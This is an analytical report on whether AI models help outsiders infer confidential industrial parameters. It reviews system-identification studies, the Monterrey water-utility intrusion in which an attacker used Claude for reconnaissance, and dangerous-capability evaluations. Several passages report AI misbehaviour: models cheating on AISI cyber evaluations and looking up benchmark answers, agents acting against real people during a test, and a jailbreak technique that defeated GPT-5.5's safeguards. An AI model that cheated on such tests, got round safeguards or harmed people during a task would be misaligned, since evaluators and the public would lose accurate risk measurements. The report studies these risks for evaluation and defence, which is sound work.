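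The researchers tested the AI agent on 300 simulated plants. Its designs met all the requirements in 93% of cases, compared with 86% for an earlier AI agent and 55% for a conventional tuning program. For the most complex plants, the rates were 74%, 54% and 50%. Performance fell sharply on the harder plants when the researchers removed the tuning software and used the language model to set the numbers.

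Wang and colleagues describe the system's performance as comparable to domain experts', but they report no test in which experts designed controllers for the same plants. Their results therefore show only that the system outperformed other software.

A good design also gives little information about the controller an owner has installed. Suppose the heated tank's controller must at least halve any excess temperature within two minutes. After two minutes, 49% of the excess remains with a gain of 0.4, and 25% with a gain of 0.8. Both gains meet the requirement, so an AI system that proposed 0.8 would have designed a good controller without discovering that the real setting was 0.4.

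### Better accuracy or saved labour

Researchers acted as the owner in all of these experiments. They chose the variables, prepared the data and wrote the task, and in several cases supplied much of the model's structure.

| Study | Source of data | Were inputs recorded? | Structure supplied | Result compared with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rufolo and colleagues | Laboratory equipment, simulated reactor | Yes | None for the individual system | Similar accuracy, much faster |
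| Ziaei Bideh and Gryak | Simulations | The systems had none | List of permitted operations | Slightly more systems predicted |
| Shen and colleagues | Simulated generators | Yes, on request | Names and meanings of variables | Much lower error |
| Piga and Forgione | Laboratory tanks, drone flights | Yes | Descriptions and suggested methods | Equal to or better than published results |
| Derner and colleagues | Laboratory equipment | Yes | A description, in half the runs | Lower error on two of three systems |
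| Li and colleagues | Simulated machine | Yes | Equations and limits | No comparison for parameter estimates |
| Wang and colleagues | None, as the plant model was given | Not applicable | Complete plant model | More successful designs |

AI improved accuracy in some of these tests, most clearly for the simulated generators. But the baselines were mainly standard programs run with fixed settings. An expert would have adjusted those programs, added physical knowledge and noticed any impossible results. An AI system that beats SINDy may therefore do no better than an engineer who uses SINDy well.

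AI agents plausibly save labour, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Choosing and adjusting a model can take a specialist a long time, and an agent can do much of that work for a few dollars. However, the experiments compare computing times, such as the hours needed to train a neural network. These comparisons do not show how long an engineer would have taken, or how much of the time saved would go into checking the agent's work.

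Saving labour gets specialists the same result sooner, and it could give novices a result that was previously out of reach. None of these experiments compared novices working with and without AI, so they don't measure uplift. Specialists set up the tasks, and Piga and Forgione say that human expertise remains essential for guiding the agent and validating its models.

### Uses for owners

Owners have good reasons to want these tools. Grid operators compare their simulations with recordings of real disturbances and correct the models that do not match. If a generator's model is wrong, the operator may misjudge how the grid would respond to a sudden failure. A tool that finds the missing term in an equation could speed up those corrections.

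Manufacturers could save time on tuning. Li and colleagues started their simulated machine with a controller based on deliberately inaccurate values, such as a friction of 10 instead of 15. After two rounds of adjustment by the AI system, the typical error in the sheet's tension fell from 2.36 newtons to 1.04, compared with 1.62 for a conventional advanced controller. They also designed the system to distinguish problems that retuning can solve from those that need a repair, such as a worn bearing.

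A pre-trained network can help an owner who has only a short record. For the coupled motors, Rufolo and colleagues used one to generate artificial readings from 300 real ones, then trained a conventional model on both. Adding the artificial readings raised the share of variation that the model typically explained from 70% to 88% for one output and from 88% to 93% for the other.

Engineers can also use models based on physical components to simulate the next version of a product before anyone builds it, by changing a component in the model. Frochte and Schmidt found that even the smallest open language model they tested could produce usable models of the magnet when given a good briefing by the person who built the magnet. A company can run that language model on its own computers, so it would not have to send confidential measurements to an AI provider.

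*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes language models as extending what control engineers can do, not replacing them. Its examples include writing simulation code and checking whether data varies enough to be informative. An outsider could also use that check to find out early on that a record was not worth analysing.

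### What an outsider would lack

An outsider's chances depend heavily on how they got their data. Someone with a complete leaked record, including the inputs and column names, would be in about the same position as the researchers in these experiments. For a simple system, an agent might then produce an accurate predictive model within an hour, but the model's parameters could still be wrong if the record didn't contain enough information to determine them.

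Someone who relied on public data or physical traces would usually have much less. They might know a plant's total power use but not the power of each heater, or have only hourly averages for a controller that reacts within seconds. Shen and colleagues came closest to testing this when they removed some variables from SINDy's data, which raised its error from 4.72% to 17.73%. They did not repeat that test with the language model, but it progressed slowly before it received the missing currents, which suggests that missing variables hindered it too.

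An outsider also has fewer ways to fill gaps in the data. Derner and colleagues' agent can interview the user before it starts. In one session, it inferred what the columns in the robot's data files probably meant. It is instructed to ask for whatever it cannot determine from the data, such as what the system is and which units it uses. An owner can answer those questions, or change an input and record what happens, but an outsider may have to guess, and the agent would then build its model on that guess.

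Better language models will probably reduce some of these difficulties. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Shen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, both far behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger model should choose better equations, make fewer coding errors and catch more physical impossibilities, but it could not recover anything that the operating data and outside knowledge leave undetermined.

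## What recorded attacks show about process knowledge

In the experiments with operating data, researchers had the data a plant's owner would have. Real attackers usually start outside the plant, and investigators sometimes publish what those attackers managed to learn. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, Cary and Cebul (2020) expected machine learning to help skilled attackers model an industrial process but to do little for unskilled ones. The investigators' reports provide a rough test of that forecast.

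### The 2020 forecast

Cary and Cebul, writing for a policy research centre at Georgetown University, began with the difficulty of process comprehension, or understanding how a particular plant works. A company may make the same product in two factories with very different control systems, so what an attacker learns at one may be of little use at the other. In past operations, attackers spent as long as seven months inside a target's network before acting.

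Even skilled attackers made serious mistakes. In 2014, intruders who were only gathering information reportedly shut down a plant by accident. In 2017, an error in the attackers' software shut down an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia, which ended the operation without lasting damage.

Machine learning could reduce such failures if attackers trained a model on the telemetry stored in the plant's historian. They would spend less time piecing together documents and could test their plans on the model first. Cary and Cebul cited an experiment in which researchers modelled a small water treatment testbed from historian data alone, and their findings from the model also held for the testbed. But the testbed lacked the mechanical safety devices that protect many real plants. Such devices may not be connected to the network, so a model of a plant trained only on its historian data could omit them.

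Cary and Cebul wrote that this capability would "make the good attackers better". They thought unskilled attackers would gain nothing from it because they would still have to get the data out of the plant, handle its proprietary equipment and understand the engineering. Building the model would also require skills that earlier attackers had not needed.

The forecast was about models trained on one plant's records. It did not cover general-purpose language models, which can also explain unfamiliar equipment and write software. So even if the forecast is right about modelling a process, it could be wrong about how much AI in general would help a novice.

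### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico. The attacker had been breaking into Mexican government bodies since December. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help examine the part about the utility.

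According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, which draws on more than 350 of the recovered files, the attacker used commercial AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work. While surveying the office network, Claude found a server that connected the utility's business computers to its industrial systems. Nobody had given it any background on industrial systems, but it correctly recognised what the server was for and rated it an important target. It tried to get in and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

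Reconstructing a confidential fact involves finding data, interpreting it, fitting a model and checking the result. Claude did a simple form of interpretation when it recognised a type of system, but it did not estimate a set point, a controller gain or any other confidential parameter. As far as Dragos could tell, the attacker never saw anything beyond the server, so there was probably no telemetry from which to estimate such parameters.

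Recognition is also easier, because vendors publish documentation explaining what this kind of server does, while no manual contains a particular utility's pressures and controller settings.

Dragos concludes that current AI models give attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, but make those systems more visible to someone already inside an office network. Claude identified the server within hours of the break-in, and Dragos says a person working by hand would typically take considerably longer, though it gives no figure. Dragos also expects attackers to need less knowledge of their own as models get better at recognising industrial software.

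Nobody knows what this attacker could have done without AI, so it is unclear how much they gained from it. Dragos says the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, but someone who leaves the work to a model has few chances to show any. The attacker probably had some experience breaking into computers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, according to Gambit, the campaign used manual methods against several victims. The case therefore looks more like a competent intruder getting help in an unfamiliar field than a novice getting help with everything.

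### Engineering knowledge and physical damage

An attacker who knows that a server leads to a set of pumps may still not know how the pumps behave. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that such engineering knowledge separates attacks that cause damage from those that are only a nuisance. Its evidence comes mainly from *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a review by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the security company's industrial research team. Only a handful of the roughly forty incidents in the review reached machinery.

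Attackers destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Kaspersky ICS CERT says the attackers showed a considerable understanding of how modern refrigeration systems work. Malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants was near the opposite extreme. The version researchers analysed could not have harmed a plant, because a programming error made it delete itself and its developers had left important parts unfinished.

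The contrast fits the argument but is weaker evidence than it appears, because the programming error would have stopped the software however well its developers understood water treatment. The unfinished parts are stronger evidence, because they included those meant to operate the plant's equipment. Still, two cases are too few to separate the effect of engineering knowledge from the effects of patience, money and ordinary programming skill.

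The argument also applies only to physical damage. An attacker can stop production without understanding the process, by disabling the computers a business needs to run. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) includes a June attack on the Australian company Mackay Sugar, which found intruders in its general computer systems and took about two weeks to get all three of its mills running again. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* reports that many of the most disruptive incidents of 2025 likewise never involved direct manipulation of industrial controllers.

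Help Net Security and Kaspersky interpret the Monterrey case differently. Help Net Security overstates what Claude did when it says that a model able to recognise an industrial server and explain its importance supplies "exactly the ingredient" whose absence has kept such attacks rare. The knowledge that mattered at the food producer was how a refrigeration system fails, and nothing in the Monterrey files shows a model supplying similar knowledge.

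Kaspersky calls the Monterrey attempt "tentative and unsuccessful" but expects AI to soon make up for attackers' missing expertise. It argues that public AI models are gaining specialist knowledge because industrial companies bring them more and more engineering problems. That would require AI providers to train their models on what these companies submit, and Kaspersky offers no evidence that they do.

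### The US advisory of August 2026

In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write malicious software for this widely used family of industrial controllers. They said the activity was aimed at American facilities in sectors including manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food. The agencies believe the attackers are studying their targets and refining their software so that they can cause disruption later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

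The agencies say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such software. They do not say how large the reduction is, how many attackers are involved or how skilled those attackers already were. The advisory is therefore good evidence that attackers use AI for this purpose, but much weaker evidence that novices can now do what only experts could before.

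An advisory from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA lists "proprietary process recipes", control strategies and facility configurations among the data that a break-in could expose. The agencies do not report that this has happened. An intruder who read a recipe from a controller would be copying it, not inferring it. The agencies say AI helps attackers write the software that gets them in, but they give no evidence on whether AI could work out a recipe from indirect traces.

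### How attackers have obtained confidential facts

There appears to be no public case of an attacker using AI to reconstruct a confidential industrial or infrastructure parameter. Attackers known to have obtained such information mostly copied it. In April 2026, the World Economic Forum (2026) summarised a US government warning about attacks on energy, water and local government systems, in which the attackers had taken sensitive system files. The SANS Institute reports that attackers increasingly target engineering firms and equipment suppliers, which often hold detailed documentation for many plants.

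Some attack groups seem to be learning how industrial processes work. According to the SANS Institute, during 2025 they moved from searching broadly for industrial equipment to deliberately studying how commands travel through a plant and affect the physical process. They did this by targeting the equipment directly, and the institute does not mention AI.

Someone who can steal a drawing has little reason to infer its contents from electricity prices or the sound of a motor, which may partly explain why there are no recorded cases of reconstruction. Inference is most useful to people who cannot break in or do not want to risk it, such as commercial competitors, and they would not normally appear in a list of cyberattacks.

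In a Taiwanese case from April 2026, police arrested a student for interfering with the high-speed railway's radio system. The interference held up four trains for 48 minutes. According to media reports summarised in Kaspersky ICS CERT's list of incidents, the student had inferred some of the system's settings from its radio transmissions, and an accomplice had supplied others. The railway had reportedly not changed those settings in 19 years. Nothing in Kaspersky's account suggests that the student used AI. The settings also revealed little about how the trains worked, because they belonged to a communication system.

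Cary and Cebul's forecast therefore remains largely untested. They expected skilled attackers to model plants from stolen records, and no public case shows anyone doing so. They also expected that unskilled attackers couldn't do it. The record so far is consistent with that, but it would look the same if none had tried.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

Many people who work in industrial security now believe that AI helps novices a great deal. Alspach (2026) interviewed several of them in November for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*. Samuel Linares, who leads industrial security at the consultancy Accenture, said AI models could guide even a person who knows nothing about industrial systems into doing "very dangerous things". Others said attackers could now learn from a model what they once had to learn from an engineer. All of the interviewees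 work for companies that sell security products or services. The article's real-world example is Monterrey, where the attempt to reach the industrial systems failed.

WaterISAC, through which water utilities share security information, gives a more restrained assessment in its notice *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. It agrees that AI increases the number of people who can target industrial systems, but adds that AI-enabled attacks are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated.

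Jimmy Wylie, a Dragos researcher, tested how much AI helps with the harder task of developing malicious software for industrial systems. According to IIoT World, he found that AI sped up the work but did not reduce the expertise needed, because the developer still had to understand the physical system and test the software on suitable equipment. Dragos also says the Monterrey case shows that attackers need less knowledge. Both findings can be true, because recognising an industrial server takes far less expertise than developing software that works on the equipment behind it.

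The best evidence on who gains more comes from a trial of general hacking. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation RAND recruited 157 people with different levels of skill and gave half of them access to AI models. The participants attempted three exercises, each simulating a complete attack.

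| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in completion rate with AI, easiest exercise | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among those who completed an exercise | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Both rows suggest that novices gained more, but all of the differences in speed and most of those in completion could be due to chance. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. Novices benefited most on the opening questions, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to some mix of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. The Monterrey case fits this pattern, because the model helped someone get started in an unfamiliar field.

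The trial may understate what AI can do now because it ended in January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have surpassed. Half of the participants with AI also had a model refuse at least one request. But none of the exercises required knowledge of a physical process, so the results may overstate how much a novice would gain from AI in an industrial setting.

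The RAND results are consistent with Cary and Cebul's 2020 forecast, which was about causing precise physical damage, a far harder task than the easiest exercise in the trial. If AI helps novices with easy tasks and experts with hard ones, novices could improve more while experts remain the only people able to cause that kind of damage. In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly predicted that, in the near term, only highly capable states would realise AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would rely on commercial and open models.

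Anthropic suggests that the distinction may be going out of date. It studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that what separates low-risk from high-risk users is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", or how well they organise the AI's work. The sample may not be typical, because Anthropic says it chose accounts for which it had enough detail to assess the techniques used. The finding also concerns cyberattacks in general, not just industrial ones.

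### Why incident reports would miss most inference

Someone who infers a parameter from market data, a sound recording or a satellite image doesn't need access to the owner's network, so the owner's security staff have nothing to detect. Attackers who do break in can still analyse stolen telemetry on their own computers. The Monterrey case is so well documented because Gambit recovered the attacker's files, whereas most investigators see only what happened on the victim's side.

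Victims publicly confirmed 163 incidents at industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kaspersky. Suppose investigators had examined 163 typical incidents for signs that AI had reconstructed a confidential parameter, and had found none. If they could always recognise such a reconstruction, they could be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1.8% of incidents. If they would notice only one in ten, that limit rises to about 18%. When the inference uses public data, their chance of noticing it is close to zero, so finding no cases would be almost no evidence of how often it occurs.

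Unlike victims, AI companies can see what their users ask for. In a September report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) tries to measure uplift in individual cases. But a company that sees a user estimate a controller setting generally cannot check whether the estimate was right, and it cannot see what people do with open models on their own machines.

The most knowledgeable attackers may also be the hardest to find. In the second quarter of 2026, researchers disclosed malware from 2005 that had quietly corrupted the results of engineering simulations. Kaspersky considers its developers' technical understanding close to that behind Stuxnet, which destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. If expert operations can stay hidden for two decades while clumsy ones are discovered within months, the public record will understate what attackers can do.

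Many of the organisations that describe these incidents have something to sell. Dragos recommends that operators monitor their industrial networks, a service it provides. SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in June the company also launched an AI product for security analysts. The promotional page for its full Monterrey report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, emphasises "what the AI did without being asked". Dragos's statement that it saw no new industrial capability is more credible because a more alarming conclusion would have promoted its products better.

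Incident reports also lag behind the technology. The Monterrey attacker never got past the server, but *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes an October laboratory test in which AI models met every objective in eight industrial scenarios.

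## What capability evaluations measure and what they leave out

The October laboratory test, run by the consultancy Booz Allen, was a dangerous-capability evaluation. In this kind of test, evaluators give an AI model a task, usually in a simulation, that could cause harm in the real world, and they record how often the model succeeds. AI companies use the results to decide who may use a new model and with what restrictions.

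Several evaluations now involve industrial systems, but they test whether a model can break into a simulated plant or plan an attack on one. A model might do well at either task without inferring any confidential parameter, so neither a high score nor a low one reliably shows how good it is at inferring them.

### From a test score to a release decision

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 advanced AI systems by late 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists its methods, which range from questions marked by software to simulated networks that a model has to explore. Most of these methods measure what a model can do by itself, though AISI also runs human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people complete a task.

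A company can compare evaluation results with thresholds it set in advance. Anthropic's compliance framework has two tiers for cyber risk. A Tier 1 model can give meaningful help with operations that use known techniques, but large operations still depend on human input. A Tier 2 model can run a complete operation by itself and develop new ways to attack. In September 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and said the model was getting closer to Tier 2.

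The tier helps determine which safeguards a model needs before its general release. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1's scores were high enough to justify extra safeguards, including filters for potentially harmful cyber requests. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model answers any request that the filters flag.

Evaluations often lead developers to give different users different access, rather than simply releasing or withholding a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

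Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off to see what the underlying model could do. Such tests don't measure whether safeguards hold up, which may still be unclear when a model is released. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a single technique that made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answer every malicious cyber query in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

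Inferring confidential parameters does not clearly fit into this system. Anthropic's summary of its two cyber tiers does not mention it. An intruder who used a model to analyse stolen telemetry might count as conducting a cyber operation, but a competitor who estimated a recipe from published data would not. AISI's list of the areas it tests also has no separate entry for it.

There is reason to give inferring confidential parameters a lower priority than automated AI research or new biological and chemical weapons, where the worst outcomes are far worse than the loss of a coating recipe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company recently revised its thresholds for those areas. But without a threshold for inference, even a very high score would not require any particular safeguard. Filters would also have trouble detecting misuse, because a request to fit an equation to a temperature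 record looks the same whether the record belongs to the user or to somebody else.

### The Cooling Tower range

AISI built two simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, to test whether models can carry out a long series of steps without help. The Last Ones represents a company's office network and has 32 steps. Cooling Tower represents an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both, the model starts with access to the network and a stated objective.

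| Reported in 2026 | Model | Cooling Tower | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Not completed | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Not completed | 2 of 10, or 3 of 10 in AISI's May figures |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 |
| July | Claude Opus 5, early version | Not completed | 8 of 10 |

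The April failure provided little evidence about the model's industrial skill. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck on parts of the range that involved ordinary computer systems, so the test may not have measured what it could do with the industrial ones.

About a month later, a newer version of the same model became the first to complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that such jumps do not always require a new model release. A score therefore applies to one version of a model, and companies often give evaluators an early version different from the one they release.

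In July, Anthropic published AISI's results for Claude Opus 5, which did better than Mythos Preview on the office network but did not complete Cooling Tower. Its best attempt captured three of the range's five flags, which mark progress. Claude Mythos 5, also newer than Mythos Preview, had not completed the range either. AISI said it could not draw a strong conclusion about Opus 5's ability to attack industrial systems.

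The newer models may not be worse, because ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time.

AISI does not appear to have published a newer result, and its summaries of its work up to late October 2026 do not mention one. Two events may have contributed to the gap. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that AISI had no part in testing Mythos 5.1 before its release, a first for an Anthropic model. AISI had also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October.

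The best models of late 2026 may therefore score much higher on Cooling Tower than the published results. Townsend reports that AI models in the Booz Allen test got from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. But that test involved a different laboratory and different tasks, so it cannot substitute for the results missing from AISI's series.

Both of AISI's ranges are also easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. They contain weaknesses common in real networks, and nobody responds to the signs of intrusion they record. However, AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and expects that a higher limit would improve the scores.

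### Tests of attack planning

Frenos, a company that sells security products, tested whether AI models could plan an attack on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan.

| Models | Successful attempts at a complete plan |
|---|---|
| Three most successful models | About 90% |
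| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9–31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

(An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.)

Chance is unlikely to explain such large differences. If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made 252, and random variation would usually move a score by no more than about six percentage points. But Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell why three frontier models did so much worse than the leaders. They may have been worse at planning, or they may have refused some requests.

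A plan can also look complete but fail because of one wrong assumption about the equipment. AISI had a similar problem in biology, where it scored models' written experimental plans out of ten, so it had some of the experiments carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores reflected what would work. Sabin mentions no such check on Frenos's plans and does not say how the company decided that a plan had succeeded.

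Frenos has a commercial interest in showing that industrial companies face a growing threat. Its figures may still be accurate, but outsiders can do little to check them without the missing names and criteria. The scores could also be too low. Harry Thomas, a Frenos co-founder, said that the models had fairly simple tools and that better ones might have helped them.

### Why these tests do not isolate inference

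Cooling Tower may require some inference, but it also requires the model to move through a network and get past access controls. A model could complete the range by reading every setting it needed from a file, or fail because it never reached the sensor readings, even if it could have worked out the whole process from them.

The Frenos test avoids the problem of gaining access, but it gave the models information about their targets, so they may have had little left to infer. A 90% success rate shows that a model can combine facts into a plan, but not whether it could have discovered them.

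Scoring the parts of a task separately would help. CyScenarioBench, a set of tests by the company Irregular, has separate levels for single tasks, sequences of tasks and complete simulated operations. But Anthropic reports only one overall figure for each model, such as 47.0% for Mythos 5 and 33.7% for Opus 5. Even a full breakdown would cover hacking skills, not the estimation of physical parameters.

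The system identification experiments isolate one part of inference, fitting a model, but they used an owner's data and did not measure uplift.

### What a direct test would need

Evaluators could test this capability directly with simulated plants. They would choose each plant's parameters and release only the data an outsider might see, such as hourly power totals or unlabelled readings. They would know every correct answer, and no real company's secrets would be at risk. Ground truth is much scarcer in real data, as Ravi found with the Texas electricity records.

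Some of the test plants should have unusual parameters, because if every heated tank used ordinary tap water, a model could score well by using typical values instead of the data. Evaluators could measure this by asking some participants to estimate the parameters from a description of the plant alone. If those participants did as well as the ones who had the data, the test would be measuring general knowledge.

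Several comparisons are necessary to find out who gains from AI:

| Participants | Tools | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Internet and conventional software | What a novice can already do |
| Novices | The same tools and an AI model | Uplift for novices |
| Experts | Internet and conventional software | What a specialist can already do |
| Experts | The same tools and an AI model | Uplift for experts |
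| None | Conventional software with fixed settings | What requires no skill or AI |
| None | An AI model working alone | What requires no human help |

Comparison with conventional software matters because a novice with an AI model might recover a parameter that a free program would have found automatically. In that case, the AI model would have added little to what the novice could already do.

AISI has run a similar comparison in biology. Non-experts who used advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for an experiment, compared with a group that had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the AI group's success rate would be about 54%, or 2.7 times as high. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.8 to 7.9, would put the AI group's rate between 41% and 66%.

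Such studies need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%, evaluators would need about 80 people in each group, or 320 for the four groups of novices and experts. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 290 in each group. RAND's hacking trial had far fewer, which helps explain why its results were uncertain. Testing each person on several plants would help, but less than recruiting more people, because the same person's results on different plants tend to be similar.

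### Scoring an answer that nobody could know

Some of the records should not contain enough information to determine the answer, and participants should get credit for saying so. Suppose a test has 100 plants, and the data determine the parameter for only 60 of them. One participant estimates the parameter for every plant and gets 55 right, including 5 lucky guesses among the 40 plants where the data don't determine it. A more careful participant estimates it only for the 60, gets 48 right, and correctly reports that it can't be determined for the other 40. Without credit for those 40 reports, the first participant would score higher, 55 to 48.

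If the score is the number of correct estimates, the participant who guesses wins by 55 to 48. A better rule might give one point for a correct estimate from a sufficient record and one for recognising an insufficient record, and subtract one for any other answer. Lucky guesses about insufficient records would lose a point because the participant had no basis for them. The careful participant would then score 48 + 40 − 12 = 76, and the one who guesses would score 50 − 10 − 40 = 0.

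Whether the data are sufficient depends on what participants may assume. The heated tank's feedback record did not determine the tank's size by itself, but it did when combined with a rough estimate of the supply temperature. Evaluators who invent the plants also decide how common each kind is, so they can calculate the best score that any analyst could achieve. For two equally common tanks with identical records, that score is 50%, however skilled the model is.

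Evaluators also have to decide whether to tell a model if each answer it submits is correct. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested models both ways and let them submit up to 999 answers to each task. ("Inference" in the title means running a trained model.) Without this feedback, a model was told only that its answer had been saved, so it had to judge for itself when it had solved the task.

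An outsider is not told whether a guess is right, so a direct test of inference should accept only one final answer. If the test gave feedback, a model facing two tanks of different sizes with identical records could try one size, learn that it was wrong, and submit the other. It would appear to have inferred the size from records that cannot determine it.

Scores also depend on how much computing power a model can use. McFadyen and colleagues gave models computing budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual, and scores rose substantially on several tests. They recommend reporting how a score changes with the budget, because a single low limit can make a model look less capable than it is. With invented plants, evaluators could also see how close a score was to the best possible one, and so whether a larger budget could still raise it.

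Testing the search for data would normally require internet access, which creates risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents in its incident had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI has since tightened that access and begun monitoring its tests as they run. If the test used invented plants, a closed library of invented filings, market tables and manuals could replace the internet. This would be safer but less realistic, because even a large library would contain far fewer irrelevant documents than the web.

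### How much better inference would matter

An inference is often only one stage of a larger project. Suppose a company wants to copy a rival's coating. It has to infer the curing schedule, and then it has to do everything else, such as obtaining the materials and running the process reliably. If the stages are independent:

chance of success = chance of correct inference × chance that everything else works

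If the company infers the schedule correctly 20% of the time and everything else works 10% of the time, the project succeeds 2% of the time. If an AI model raises the success rate for inference to 90%, the project succeeds 9% of the time, which is 4.5 times as often. Even perfect inference could not raise the project's success rate above 10%.

A test of the whole project might not detect this large improvement in inference. In ten attempts, the number used on AISI's ranges, a project with a 2% success rate has about an 82% chance of failing every time, and one with a 9% success rate still has a 39% chance. An evaluator could easily record no successes in either case, whereas a separate test of the inference stage would probably show the difference at once.

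The calculation assumes that a company's success at inference is independent of its success at the other stages. In practice, a company with good chemists may be better at both. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies can infer the schedule and 10 can do everything else. If those 10 are all among the 20, then 10% succeed, compared with 2% under independence. An AI model that raised the number of companies able to infer the schedule to 90 would not increase the number that succeed, because every company that could do the rest could already infer it.

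The opposite would happen if none of the 10 companies that could do everything else could infer the schedule. No company would then succeed without AI, and a model that solved the inference for all of them would raise the success rate from zero to 10%. How much harm AI adds therefore depends on who lacks the skill it supplies, which average success rates do not show.

The 10% ceiling holds however the skills overlap, but only if the other stages stay as hard as before. With a correct schedule, the company might know which oven to buy and avoid many failed trials. The AI model could also help with the materials and the production. If the other stages together then succeeded 30% of the time, 90% success at inference would give 27% overall.

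How much repeated attempts help depends on whether they are independent. With a 2% chance of success each time, 50 independent attempts would give about a 64% chance of at least one success. But attempts that use the same data are not independent. If the data do not determine the schedule and the company makes the same wrong assumption each time, repeating the attempt will not improve its chances.

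Sometimes inference is the only stage. A rival that wants to know a power station's offers only has to infer them, so an increase from 20% to 90% is the full effect.

### How much of a test to publish

Published test questions can soon stop measuring what a model can do. NIST checked how AI models had solved Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and found that GPT-5 had looked up three answers online and another model had looked up one. Models can also learn published answers during training, which is harder to detect. Irregular keeps the tasks in CyScenarioBench private for this reason.

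Keeping a test private does not prevent every kind of cheating. In a test with invented industrial plants, a model might find the simulator's files and read the parameters from them. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model reached its answer as well as whether the answer was right.

The risk of misuse is another reason to withhold details of an evaluation. AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks. An invented plant's parameters are harmless, but a full record of how a model inferred them could show someone how to do the same for a real plant. Withholding the code may not be enough if an AI agent can rebuild it from a written description. In October, AISI tested whether agents could do this with biological AI tools.

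Too much secrecy makes the results hard to use, as the Frenos test shows. Readers need to know which models took part, how many people or attempts there were, what tools and budgets they had, and how the scoring worked. None of this would reveal how to infer a real company's settings. Evaluators could publish these details with the overall results, and let other testing bodies inspect the tasks and repeat the analysis in private.

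Invented plants make the choice easier because a simulator can produce new ones for every test. Evaluators could publish a few simple examples without making the rest less useful as tests, as long as a model could not work out the simulator's hidden rules from them.

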